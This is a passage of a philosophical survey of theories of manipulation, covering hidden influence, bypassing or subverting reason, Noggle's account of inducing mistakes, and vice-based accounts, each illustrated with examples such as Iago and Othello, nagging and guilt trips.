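Kant's ethics explains why that would be wrong. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. By humanity he means, roughly, the capacity to reason and set ends for oneself. The word "merely" matters because people constantly use one another without doing anything wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get food. Each knows what the other wants and is content to play a part in it.

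Kant contrasts this with a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he does not intend to. The lender cannot agree to this scheme, because it works only while the lender doesn't know about it. Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, quotes Christine Korsgaard's explanation that such a victim is not in a position to choose freely to contribute to the other person's end. The police who talked Smith down from the water tower were in the same position, because they thought they were saving a life and could not have chosen to help with a plan they knew nothing about.

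Philosophers disagree about what exactly Kant's rule requires. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, says the rule is difficult to spell out precisely and defends a reading based on the other person's actual consent rather than on what they could consent to. Smith violates the rule on either reading.

Joseph Raz reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of autonomy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an autonomous life requires certain mental abilities, enough options, and independence from the will of others. A robber who demands money at gunpoint takes away an option, whereas a manipulator interferes with how the target decides. Raz thinks both subject one person's will to another's.

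Manipulation can even look like the worse violation. The robbery victim knows that handing over the money was not a free choice, but people whose reasoning someone has quietly redirected may defend the result as their own decision and act on it again. If autonomy requires critical reflection on what moves us, influences we don't notice undermine it because we cannot examine and reject them. This is true even when the result is good for us, so the autonomy-based view can explain why people resent learning that they were manipulated for their own benefit.

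Raz says that manipulation "perverts" a decision, but he leaves open exactly what the manipulator does to it. The simplest answer is that the manipulator hides something from the person deciding.

### Hidden influence

In *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Persuaders appeal openly to the target's judgement, and coercers are open about what will happen if the target refuses. But manipulators steer the decision covertly, usually by exploiting a weakness in how the target thinks or feels.

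On this definition, the influence must be hidden from the target, whether or not other people know about it. Targets may know that someone is trying to influence them, provided they don't see how the influence works. The surgeon's patient knows that she is receiving advice, but probably does not notice that the way the surgeon frames the survival rate affects her choice. The second half of the definition excludes influences that the target has overlooked but could easily spot.

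Alan Strudler had earlier described a more specific kind of manipulation, in which the influence works only because the target is unaware of it. Not all hidden influence fits this description. If the patient learned about framing and still chose the operation, the surgeon's influence was hidden but did not depend on the patient being unaware of it.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum developed their account because they thought digital technology had made hidden influence much easier. Companies that record what people do online can learn what each person is susceptible to, and when. They cite a 2017 news report that Facebook had told advertisers it could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied offering tools to target people by mood. Online platforms can also change what each user sees from moment to moment, whereas a billboard shows everyone the same thing. And people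 stop noticing a device once they are used to it, as they do with glasses, so they rarely ask how it affects what they do.

Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, compare online manipulation with Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago uses a planted handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful, until Emilia exposes him. People manipulated online rarely have someone like Emilia to expose the manipulator. Even users who suspect something may not know who is responsible, or whether anyone intended it.

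### Influence in plain sight

Nagging, however, is done openly. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening for a month wants the parent to know what is going on. The adolescents who press their friend to smoke are equally open, as are many people who use guilt trips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation treats all three as common examples, and targets can hardly fail to notice them.

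One reply is that the manipulator hides an intention, even if the influence itself is obvious. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and a target who mistakes someone's purpose may be less likely to think about whether to resist. This fits Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend, but not the teenager, who intends to get a phone and says so. Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and make those intentions deniable. But a teenager who announced "I'm going to keep asking until you give in" would still be nagging, and the announcement would probably make the nagging more effective.

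A defender could instead say that open pressure is not manipulation, even if people call it that. There is some reason to separate the two, since parents who give in know what moved them and can resolve not to give in next time, whereas the target of a hidden influence cannot. Open pressure and hidden influence may be different wrongs that share a name. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that if manipulative acts have no feature in common, no single moral reason can count against all of them. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks the common feature is carelessness rather than concealment.

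Secrecy is not enough for manipulation either. Teachers sometimes lower their voices to get a noisy class to quieten down and listen. The pupils may not notice, and could not easily work out why they went quiet, but it would be strange to say the teacher manipulated them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could answer that the teacher exploits no weakness. In that case, exploitation matters at least as much as secrecy, and we need to know what counts as exploiting a weakness in someone's reasoning.

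### What "bypassing" could mean

Many philosophers say that manipulators bypass reason. Strictly, this means they produce behaviour without any input from the target's deliberation. Subliminal advertising and hypnosis would do this if they worked as people imagine. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, takes a clearer example from Alfred Mele's work on free will. A dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder and hires psychologists to replace her values, much as psychologists replaced Sally's.

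Few deans have access to such psychologists, and subliminal messages and hypnosis are almost certainly much less effective than their reputation suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry begins with ten methods that everyday manipulators use, including charm, exaggeration, and making people feel guilty or doubt their own judgement. None of them bypasses deliberation completely. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has still thought about what to do, and has taken the guilt into account. The strict reading thus leaves out nearly all the manipulation that people complain about. Eric Cave extends the idea to influences that work on unconscious motives, but does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

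If we say instead that an influence bypasses reason whenever it introduces something non-rational into deliberation, guilt trips count as manipulation, but so do many influences that seem innocent. The picture of damaged lungs counts because it influences smokers without giving them new information. A mother who asks her son how he would feel if someone took his toys is appealing to the Golden Rule, but her question counts because she wants him to feel something as well as draw a conclusion. Dressing up for an interview counts too. We could call all of this manipulation and add that only some manipulation is wrong, but we would still need a way to tell which.

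A Kantian might accept this result. According to Thomas Hill, Kant's duty of respect includes the idea that we should reason with people and not manipulate them by "nonrational techniques". But if reasoning with people excludes every appeal to their feelings, respect requires a coldness that few of us would want from our friends.

It is better to deny that feelings are always non-rational. On Aristotle's definitions, anger and fear involve judgements about the situation, and those judgements may be correct. A smoker who finds the picture frightening is not making a mistake, since smoking is dangerous. But some appeals to emotion are manipulative. In one of Gorin's examples, officials who want more power make frightening statements in a compliant press and then present their bill as a security measure. So we have to say which emotional appeals engage reason and which bypass it, and that is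 almost the question the idea of bypassing was supposed to answer.

### The sceptic who quotes Scripture

Gorin argues that manipulation need not bypass reason, and that manipulators often rely on their targets' ability to reason. In his best-known example, Jones is running for president of the United States and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about the existence of God and the truth of Scripture, but quotes Scripture in his speeches. His listeners infer that he is like them, and conclude that they have a reason to vote for him. Jones is counting on that inference, because his plan would not work without it.

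Jones hides his real beliefs, so the example is weaker evidence against the hidden-influence account than against the view that manipulation bypasses reason. The natural response is that he subverts the voters' reasoning without bypassing it. Gorin considers several things that subverting reasoning could mean.

Some manipulators interfere with reasoning directly. A man who has grudgingly agreed to go to a play knows that his companion has a compulsion to check the stove. He triggers it halfway to the theatre, she turns back, and they miss the play. Other manipulators cause no panic or compulsion and only take advantage of a bias the person already has. Dr Rasmussin's ninety-year-old patient, who has perhaps six months to live, insists on an expensive treatment that he considers futile. The surgeon has told her the survival rate. Rasmussin instead tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients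 do not survive the treatment, and she decides against it.

We could cover both cases by saying that manipulators stop people's reasoning from doing its job. If its job is to serve the person's own ends, Dr Rasmussin did stop his patient's reasoning from doing its job, because the patient wanted every chance of living longer. But consider James, who stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques so that he will kill himself, and Jacques does. Jacques reasons carefully throughout and does what his own beliefs and values support.

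Perhaps the job of reasoning is to lead people to what they really have reason to do, whatever they currently believe. If so, James does subvert it, by exploiting Jacques's mistake about what would follow if there were no God. Gorin replies that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, and a good reason may work best. Someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months might give you sound advice until then so that you will trust him. Gorin thinks this person is manipulating you even if he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. One could answer that he is only preparing to manipulate you, and that the advice looks sinister because of its purpose.

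### Reason turned against itself

Massimo Renzo agrees that manipulation works against reason, but denies that it does so by bypassing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, his "Why Manipulation Is Wrong" (2025) holds that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. The targets may fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Renzo earlier illustrated both possibilities with office politics. I might play on your insecurity to make you oppose a policy against discrimination, or I might persuade you to support it, with impressing the boss as your only reason.

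In both cases you do the deliberating. Someone who drugs you or hits you on the head also prevents you from acting on your reasons, but doesn't manipulate you, because you never decide anything. Tom Sawyer manipulates his friends by pretending to enjoy painting Aunt Polly's fence so that they will decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting it, which they do.

This deals with several of the earlier difficulties. Jones relies on the voters' inference, but he has made sure that it starts from a falsehood. An appeal to emotion is manipulative if its purpose is to make people respond less well to their reasons. A picture of damaged lungs may help a smoker take seriously the risks he already knows about. The same picture would be manipulative if a salesman used it to sell him a useless tonic.

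Open pressure, such as nagging, fits this view less easily. A parent who buys a nagging child a phone to get some peace may be responding sensibly to a reason, since the nagging would have gone on. Renzo distinguishes distorting how people see their reasons from changing the circumstances to give them new ones, as an army does when it places civilians in front of its soldiers so that the enemy will not shoot. He doubts that these are forms of the same thing, and the 2021 paper gives an account only of the distortion. Nagging may be a case of changing the circumstances, because it gives the parent a new reason to buy the phone.

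Renzo also has to explain why it matters that a person rather than bad luck misled someone. Suppose Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but misleading evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb. Bianca reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill him. In another version, an optical illusion misleads her in the same way. Renzo concedes to Sarah Buss, who denies that manipulation undermines autonomy, that Bianca is no less autonomous when Al deceives her than when the illusion does. Both times she makes up her own mind on the evidence. He still thinks the difference matters, and that in some cases of this kind only the manipulator is liable to harm in the victim's defence.

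The 2025 paper explains the difference in Kantian terms. Manipulators co-opt the target's practical agency, meaning the capacity to decide what to do and act on the decision, and turn it against itself. Al needs Bianca to reason because his plan relies on her reasoning to get Clint killed. Renzo calls this a special form of using someone as a means. It is a particularly direct violation of Kant's rule, because the capacity to reason is what makes people ends in the first place. But this account changes Bianca's complaint, because she can object that Al used her ability to govern herself for a purpose she would have rejected, without having to claim that he took that ability away.

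### Manipulation for the target's good

The wrong in manipulation is less clear when the target shares the manipulator's purpose. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Her friend Irving makes her feel guilty about the idea, and she stays away. If manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, it is hard to see what is wrong here, since Irving is helping Tonya keep to her own decision. Yet an honest way of helping would have been better. Defenders of the autonomy view can explain both reactions by saying that Irving undermined Tonya's autonomy briefly but strengthened it overall.

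On Renzo's view, Irving has adopted Tonya's happiness as his own end, but has not treated her as a rational agent who is free to choose whether and how to pursue her ends. He is still imposing an end on her, even though it is one she has. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) presents a welfare-based objection alongside the Kantian one. Outsiders who take over a person's choice are likely to know less than that person about what is at stake. This objection loses its force when the manipulator knows better, as Irving may, but Renzo's still applies.

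Renzo's objection may therefore be too strong. Gorin imagines a severely depressed patient who struggles to make a decision that fits her own considered judgement, so her doctor frames the options in a way that gets her to make it. Gorin calls this manipulation but does not think it is wrong in any respect, because the patient was already responding poorly to reasons and the doctor aimed at what the patient had good reason to do. Someone who sides with Renzo can reply that it would have been better to treat the depression first, if there was time. That may be true, but it does not show that the doctor wronged the patient.

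### Which reasons?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that there are many notions of reason, and that we cannot assess accounts like Renzo's without knowing which one they use. For example, a person's objective reasons depend on the facts, while their subjective reasons depend on what they believe. Jones's voters respond well to their subjective reasons, since everything they have heard suggests that he shares their faith. If manipulation had to interfere with how people respond to their subjective reasons, Jones would not be manipulating them. Moral reasons also differ from prudential ones, which concern a person's own interests. An employee who supports the anti-discrimination policy to impress the boss may have an excellent prudential reason, and responds poorly to reasons only if moral reasons are the ones that count.

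Objective reasons seem to fit most of the examples best. But people disagree about what others objectively have reason to do, and may see manipulation wherever someone makes a choice they would not make. Sarah Skwire makes this criticism of *Phishing for Phools*, in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call various sales practices manipulative. She thinks they do so because the buyers' choices seem irrational to them, and accuses them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. The criticism applies less to Renzo, because he requires an intention to make the target fall short, and a foolish purchase alone is not evidence of that intention. He still has to say which of the buyer's reasons the seller must be trying to interfere with.

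## The view that manipulation makes people go wrong

A liar tries to give someone a false belief. Perhaps manipulators similarly try to give people faulty beliefs, desires or feelings. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) gives the best-known version of this idea. Noggle wanted a definition that would cover both deception and manipulation that isn't deceptive. Satan, for example, says nothing false when he reminds the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. B. F. Skinner's students supposedly got him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door.

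### Norms for belief, desire and emotion

Noggle describes a manipulator as adjusting another person's "psychological levers". The main ones are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Our beliefs should be true, and the ones we attend to should be relevant to the matter at hand. Our desires should match our judgement about what we have most reason to do. Our emotions should fit the situation and draw our attention to what is important in it. Noggle defines manipulative action as trying to make someone fall short of these ideals, or fall further short than they already do.

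Iago influences Othello's beliefs mainly by directing Othello's attention. He drops hints about Desdemona, and Othello begins to treat things he would normally ignore, such as a misplaced handkerchief, as evidence against her, though Iago knows they are irrelevant. Iago then plays on Othello's jealousy, which would be fitting only if Desdemona were unfaithful, and Iago knows she is not.

An emotion can be unfitting even when the beliefs behind it are true. Suppose Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Paul secretly dislikes her and tries to make Peter angry about the cancellation, although Paul knows that only disappointment is fitting. If he succeeds, Peter will be angry without believing anything false about what happened.

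The definition can cover influence that hides nothing, such as sulking. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks because he wants to go somewhere else. He is trying to use Gretel's sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should. He isn't trying to change her beliefs, since she already knows what he wants.

Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, applies the same idea to a guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father, Mike, thinks she should save the money. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Barnhill adds that Mike himself must consider this much guilt unwarranted. In Barnhill's second version, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike spends the weekend telling her that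 this was wrong and that she should give the money back. Again she feels guilty and does as he says, but this time he has not manipulated her, because an embezzler ought to feel guilty.

Mike uses much the same method both times, so it is hard to distinguish the two weekends by method alone. Noggle can distinguish them, which is the main advantage of his view over the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. He allows for what he calls "non-rational counselling", in which someone works on another person's feelings or habits to improve them. One person might describe starving children in vivid detail so that another gives their suffering the weight it deserves. A psychologist might use conditioning to help a patient want to do what she already believes she has reason to do. The picture of damaged lungs is equally innocent if its makers think smokers should be more afraid than they are.

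The definition also suggests why manipulation is wrong. Rational agents try to believe what is true and to act on their best judgement, and our emotions attach us to the people and projects we care about. Someone who tries to make our beliefs, actions or emotions go wrong does not respect us as rational and moral agents, and Noggle calls such treatment a form of degradation. He considers manipulation only pro tanto wrong, so it might be permissible, for example, to manipulate people into a bad state of mind temporarily if that were the only way to get them into a much better one.

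### Bad reasons and self-interest

Claudia Mills had proposed a simpler account a year earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. They treat reasons as "causal levers", so they care whether a reason will move the target, not whether it justifies anything.

The political theorist Keith Dowding approaches the same idea by asking what honest persuasion in a democracy requires. He answers that persuaders must appeal only to reasons they accept themselves and to emotions they share on the same grounds. Noggle illustrates this with a politician who fears immigration because immigrants may become citizens and vote for the other party. If this politician tells voters to fear immigrants as criminals, he and the voters share a conclusion and even an emotion, but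 he has given them grounds that are not his own.

Mills's account covers Iago's hints well, but not manipulators who offer no reasons. In one of Barnhill's examples, people selling a house bake cookies before a viewing because the smell will make buyers more inclined to make an offer. Noggle's definition covers this case, since the smell of a house on one afternoon is a poor motive for buying it. It also explains why a bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window is not manipulating passers-by, since it is sensible to want a cookie because it smells good.

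Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's definition but thinks it is too broad. She excludes drugging someone, because manipulation has to work on a person's attitudes more directly. She also excludes lying and simple intimidation, and admits that this may look ad hoc. Her most interesting change concerns self-interest, and she argues for it with invented stories about George W. Bush. In one, Dick Cheney flatters Bush's image of himself as a tough man who makes decisions others are too timid to make, and Bush approves torture and invades Iraq. In another, Karl Rove tells Bush the same policies will help him win re-election, and Bush approves them for that reason.

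Re-election is a terrible reason to invade a country, and Barnhill stipulates that Rove knows this. On Noggle's definition, Rove therefore manipulates Bush, just as Cheney does. Barnhill thinks that only Cheney manipulates him and that Rove merely gives information and advice. She concludes that manipulation makes people fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, or are unlikely to be in the present context. Because of the word "typically", her definition can include manipulation that benefits the target. A nurse who flirts with a stubborn heart patient until he takes his medicine manipulates him for his own good, but her method still fits the definition because giving in to flirtation is not usually in a person's self-interest.

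Self-interest is probably not what separates Rove from Cheney. Suppose a colleague plays on an accountant's greed until the accountant joins a profitable fraud that is unlikely to be discovered. Barnhill's definition implies that this is not manipulation if greed of that kind usually serves a person's self-interest, but many people would say it is. The difference may instead be that Rove states a fact about the election and lets Bush decide how much it matters, while Cheney exploits an insecurity.

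### Whose standard counts?

People disagree about what is true, what is relevant and how angry or afraid one should be, so a theory that defines manipulation by the faults it induces needs a standard for what counts as a fault. Noggle uses the persuader's own standard. On this view, Iago manipulates Othello because he tries to give him a belief that Iago himself considers false and a jealousy he considers groundless. Jason Hanna argues for an objective standard.

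Suppose an engineer reads a broken gauge, wrongly concludes that a dam is about to burst, and frightens a town into leaving. She manipulated nobody if the fear is judged by her own standard, since by that standard it was fitting. But under a simple objective standard, her honest error counts as manipulation, because she deliberately caused a fear that the facts did not justify.

A fanatic who believes the dam will burst because the town tolerates sinners is as sincere as the engineer, so the persuader's standard clears him too, although he has terrified people for no good reason. A property speculator might think the dam is sound and spread panic to buy houses cheaply, when by coincidence the dam is about to burst. The objective standard clears the speculator, because the townspeople are right to be afraid. The persuader's standard therefore seems right about the engineer and the speculator,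 and the objective standard is more plausible only about the fanatic.

Noggle gives two reasons for preferring the persuader's standard. The first is that lying is judged the same way. People who assert what they believe to be false are lying even if it turns out to be true, while someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. The second is that people should be able to tell whether they are breaking a moral rule. The engineer cannot see that the gauge is broken, but she can know whether she is trying to lead people astray.

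He also considers using the target's standard, but one of his examples suggests why that would be a mistake. Two rivals are having dinner with the person they both hope to win. One is a chemist who becomes tedious when he thinks about his work, so the other mentions a new finding in his field. The chemist is grateful for what he considers relevant information, but he is tedious all evening and spoils his chances.

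Noggle accepts that on his view a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not acting manipulatively. The same is true of a child who sulks because he honestly thinks his wishes matter more than other people's, and of an advertiser who believes in the advertisement. Some readers found this hard to accept. He replies that we can still condemn these people for other faults, and that the sincere racist may be worse than one who only pretends. This is a fair reply about blame, but it does less to address what happens to the listeners, whose fear is equally groundless whether or not the speaker shares it.

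A standard based on evidence might do better than the other two. The engineer had good evidence that the dam would burst, the fanatic had none, and the speculator's evidence suggested that it was safe. But people who reason badly about their evidence could then manipulate others without realising it, and Noggle thinks it makes little sense to prohibit something that people cannot tell they are doing. According to the Stanford entry, Barnhill suspects that the ordinary use of the word "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point.

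The persuader's standard also makes manipulation very hard to detect. To know whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, we would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle infers that societies should encourage people to examine their own intentions instead of relying on blame or punishment. In politics, there may be no single person whose intentions matter. Dozens of people may work on a campaign advertisement, and only some of them may believe its message.

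### Manipulation as pressure

Hansel's sulking fits Noggle's 1996 definition because Hansel wants Gretel to misjudge how much his preference matters. Other kinds of open pressure do not seem to require any misjudgement. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife, Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." Mark isn't trying to make her think the food is good, and if he means what he says, her alarm is entirely fitting.

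Cases like this suggest that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe their patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting the physician in this way. Joel Feinberg likewise arranges the ways of getting people to act on a "spectrum of force", which runs from outright compulsion through coercion, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. Kligman and Culver describe how a conversation might move along such a scale. The persuader stops trying in good faith to convince the other person and instead applies calculated pressure wherever it seems likely to make them give in.

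Most of these writers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, but even that may be too strong. In another of Barnhill's examples, two strangers grab the same ten-dollar coat at a clearance sale, and one says angrily, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other does not expect violence but is intimidated and lets go. This is pressure that falls short of coercion on most definitions, but Barnhill does not think it is manipulation. She agrees with Robert Goodin that manipulators undermine resistance, whereas bullies overcome it.

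Another puzzle is why one word covers both pressure and trickery, when pressure works only if the target notices it and a trick usually fails if the target does. One response is to define manipulation as either one. Joel Rudinow comes close to this. He defines it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, so pressure counts only when the persuader aims it at a weakness that will make it hard to resist. Patricia Greenspan thinks instead that manipulation is a mixture of deception and coercion. Many manipulators do use both, as when teenagers exaggerate how much their friends will despise someone who refuses a cigarette. But the teenagers could apply the same pressure without exaggerating, and Iago tricks Othello without putting any pressure on him.

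A definition that joins two conditions with "or" covers more cases than either condition alone, but it does not explain what those cases have in common. Noggle thinks we should look harder for a common feature before accepting that there is none.

### Weakness of will as a mistake

Noggle offered a solution in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and developed it in a 2025 book, *Manipulation*. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. Tricks produce faulty beliefs, emotions and patterns of attention, as before. He argues that manipulative pressure works only when the target acts akratically, that is, against their own better judgement. A weak-willed choice is also a mistake, so trickery and pressure both make people go wrong.

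Someone whose friends want him to smoke may think that smoking is stupid and that their approval is not worth the risk to his health, and he may be right about both. If he smokes anyway, he has made a mistake by his own standards, although nobody has misled him. Nagging can work the same way. A parent decides that a child should wait another year for a phone, still believes this on the tenth evening of requests, and gives in from exhaustion.

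The 1996 paper already contained part of this solution. Noggle counted Satan's temptation of Christ as manipulative because Satan was trying to make Christ's strongest desire conflict with his judgement. The later account treats pressure in much the same way. The parent is tempted to buy the phone because they want the nagging to stop.

But people can give in to pressure without weakness of will, like a parent who sensibly buys the phone to get some peace. Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient may judge that a good relationship with the physician matters more than avoiding a drug of doubtful benefit. If Carola believes Mark will hurt himself, eating a bad lunch is plainly the better choice. None of these people acts against their own judgement, so on Noggle's account the pressure is not manipulation.

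He could say that such pressure is more like a mild threat, because it makes refusing worse for the target but still lets them choose sensibly. That is plausible for the parent but harder to accept for Carola, because many people would consider her husband a clear case of a manipulator. And if two patients take the drug to please the same physician, one after calm reflection and the other against her better judgement, it seems odd to say that the physician manipulated only the second.

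Shlomo Cohen, whose own book on manipulation came out within months of Noggle's, also doubts the unified account and denies that manipulation has a strict definition. In his Stanford entry, Noggle cites Cohen's discussion when he says that the claim about weakness of will may not prove convincing. Cohen and Noggle have since written responses to each other for a special issue, according to the editors De Marco and Davies in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*.

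A further doubt concerns Noggle's later account, on which manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. People often experience manipulation as a violation, but they rarely feel that way about mistakes. A hiker who gets lost by misreading a map may feel foolish, while one who gets equally lost because someone turned a signpost to mislead him has somebody to resent.

Noggle can answer this with his earlier idea that manipulators fail to respect their targets as rational agents. That explains the resentment by what the manipulator was trying to do, and the mistake plays little part. Suppose Janice sees through her father's guilt trip and flies to Brazil with a clear conscience. She has made no mistake, but she may still resent his attempt. The mistake can also be fortunate. A man who has wrongly decided to ignore a lump might see a doctor only because his sister nagged him into it against his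 own judgement. On Noggle's account she manipulated him, but it is hard to regret the mistake she caused.

### Fitting and unfitting anger

On this view, a speaker who deliberately moves an audience to unfitting anger manipulates it, but one who moves it to fitting anger does not. It implies that Kant was wrong to distrust all oratory that stirs the feelings. Noggle points out that many of Churchill's most famous wartime speeches were meant to stir emotions, and that it is implausible to call them manipulative for that reason.

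The prosecutor of the guardian who robbed an orphan may make the jury angry, because he is guilty and anger, as Aristotle understood it, is a response to a wrong. If the sum was small and she tries to make them angry enough to ruin him, she is manipulating them, unless she thinks he deserves it. She also manipulates them if she dwells on his unpleasant manners to make them forget a gap in the evidence. On Noggle's definition, she does not have to be angry herself, as long as she thinks the jury should be. Dowding's conditions are stricter, because they require speakers to express only emotions they actually feel.

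The difficulty is that people who disagree about a subject will also disagree about which feelings fit it. Barnhill recalls arguing with friends about Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speeches. She thought some of the speeches were manipulative because they were too hollow to justify the hope they inspired. Most of her friends thought the hope was justified. A few agreed that it was not, but saw nothing wrong with feeling hopeful anyway. They could not settle whether the speeches were manipulative without first settling how much reason there was for hope, which was a large part of what the election was about. Similarly, people who argue about whether a sad film is manipulative often disagree about whether the sadness is justified.

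Provoking fitting anger may sometimes be manipulative too. Klenk imagines a politician who makes sexist remarks because he expects his opponents to protest, and expects their protests to put off undecided voters. The opponents are right to be angry, but he still seems to have manipulated them. Noggle could say that the politician makes them go wrong in another way, by distracting them from what their protests will do to their chances, much as the rival at dinner distracted the chemist. That reply would work if they had not thought about the election. But they might see what he was doing and decide that such remarks needed an answer even if it lost them votes. In that case he has not led them into any fault, but he is still using their anger to win.

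## The view that the fault lies in the persuader's attitude

The politician who makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents need not lead them into error. If he still manipulates them, the explanation probably must lie in something about him. Noggle also looks at the persuader, but only at whether he aims to make someone go wrong. Other philosophers think people can manipulate without that aim, because the fault lies more generally in how manipulators approach influencing others.

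### Manipulativeness as a vice

In *Manipulativeness* (2003), Marcia Baron borrows Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between rashness and cowardice. She applies it to decisions about how much to influence other people, and whom, when, how and for what ends. Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of going too far, and the opposite vice is not going far enough. Her examples of the second, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, are keeping back advice that might help and letting a drunk guest drive home.

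English has no obvious name for the virtue in between, but a host who has it tells the drunk guest not to drive and keeps arguing when he insists that he is fine. If he asks her opinion of his new sofa the next day, she gives it once and drops the subject. Aristotle's mean is the amount that suits the situation, which isn't always a moderate amount, so the right amount of influence may be a great deal when a life is at stake.

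On this model, a good person sometimes has to persuade people, and we need not assume, as Quintilian did, that skilled persuaders are good. Someone so worried about other people's autonomy that they never offer advice has a vice too. John Adams, whom Campos faults for lacking benevolent persuasiveness, might be an example, since he did not try to change the minds of people who defended slavery.

The model also helps explain why one word covers both trickery and pressure. Jongepier and Klenk report that Baron thinks manipulation is "too varied" to have core cases. Her examples include lying, encouraging people to deceive themselves, wearing down their resistance, and playing on their guilt or fear. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection on online manipulation, Sven Nyholm says all of these steer people in an overly controlling way. Iago does this to Othello through trickery, and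 a teenager who nags for a phone does it through pressure.

But so does a robber, and his victims would not call him manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this objection and a subtler one about a person who won't stop arguing. Suppose a man has decided not to have children and has asked his sister not to bring it up again. She keeps sending him arguments, all of them sound. She has gone too far, since the decision is his, but she has only given him reasons.

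Baron could reply that there are several ways to go too far. Aristotle thought people could go wrong about anger by losing their temper too quickly or staying angry too long. Similarly, robbers, pests and manipulators might each exceed the mean in their own way. That is plausible, but we would then need something else to distinguish manipulators from robbers and pests. We would also need it to judge particular acts, because a vice is a settled trait, and someone who is usually straightforward can still manipulate a friend once, as Irving did when he made Tonya feel guilty about going back to her partner.

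### Influence that does not track reasons

Moti Gorin defines manipulation more specifically, as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Influence tracks reasons when the persuader would say something different, or nothing, if the reasons were different.

In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin explains this by comparing manipulation with honest argument. If you realised halfway through persuading someone that your argument was unsound, you would normally stop, even if they hadn't noticed and were agreeing with you, because you wanted them to be convinced for the right reasons. A manipulator would carry on because the argument was working.

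Carlos, another of Gorin's characters, has had a bad performance review. At the office party he tells his boss, Lucinda, that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. He believes this, but he would have said it even if he thought she had done it badly, because he wants her to like him. His praise is true, but its truth had nothing to do with his decision to give it. Gorin calls it "normative luck" when a manipulated person ends up doing what they have good reason to do.

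In other cases the manipulator knows that the target has no good reason to do what the manipulator wants. For example, a man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding his aim. Gorin counts this as manipulation although it involves no deception.

Kindly manipulation is harder to fit into the definition, because kind people do care about the target's reasons. Mildred has dementia and seems to have an infection, but she refuses to go to hospital. She often mistakes her son Nathaniel for her late husband, whose advice she would take. Nathaniel waits until she calls him by his father's name, then plays along and asks her to go. He does this because she has good reason to go, and he would presumably not have done it if she were well. Gorin answers that the pretence has no connection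 with that reason, since Nathaniel chose it only because it would work.

Gorin does not conclude that Nathaniel acted wrongly. He first proposes a moral principle that forbids influencing people in ways that fail to track reasons. He then adds an exception for people who cannot respond to reasons, such as a severely drunk man waving a gun. He limits this exception because a doctor may not manipulate a confused patient into a very risky procedure that would hardly help, even if the patient could not have followed an argument about it. Nathaniel's pretence might fall within the exception, since his mother needed treatment and he had already tried explaining why.

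### Not caring whether people see reasons

Klenk thinks the failure need not be deliberate. In his view, manipulators choose a method because it will get them what they want, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the target. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to respond to the reasons they have, and to do so because they recognise them. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this, and so can arguments. A health ministry that prints a picture of damaged lungs is not manipulating smokers if it chose the picture because it helps them grasp the danger, but it is manipulating them if it would just as happily have printed an irrelevant picture.

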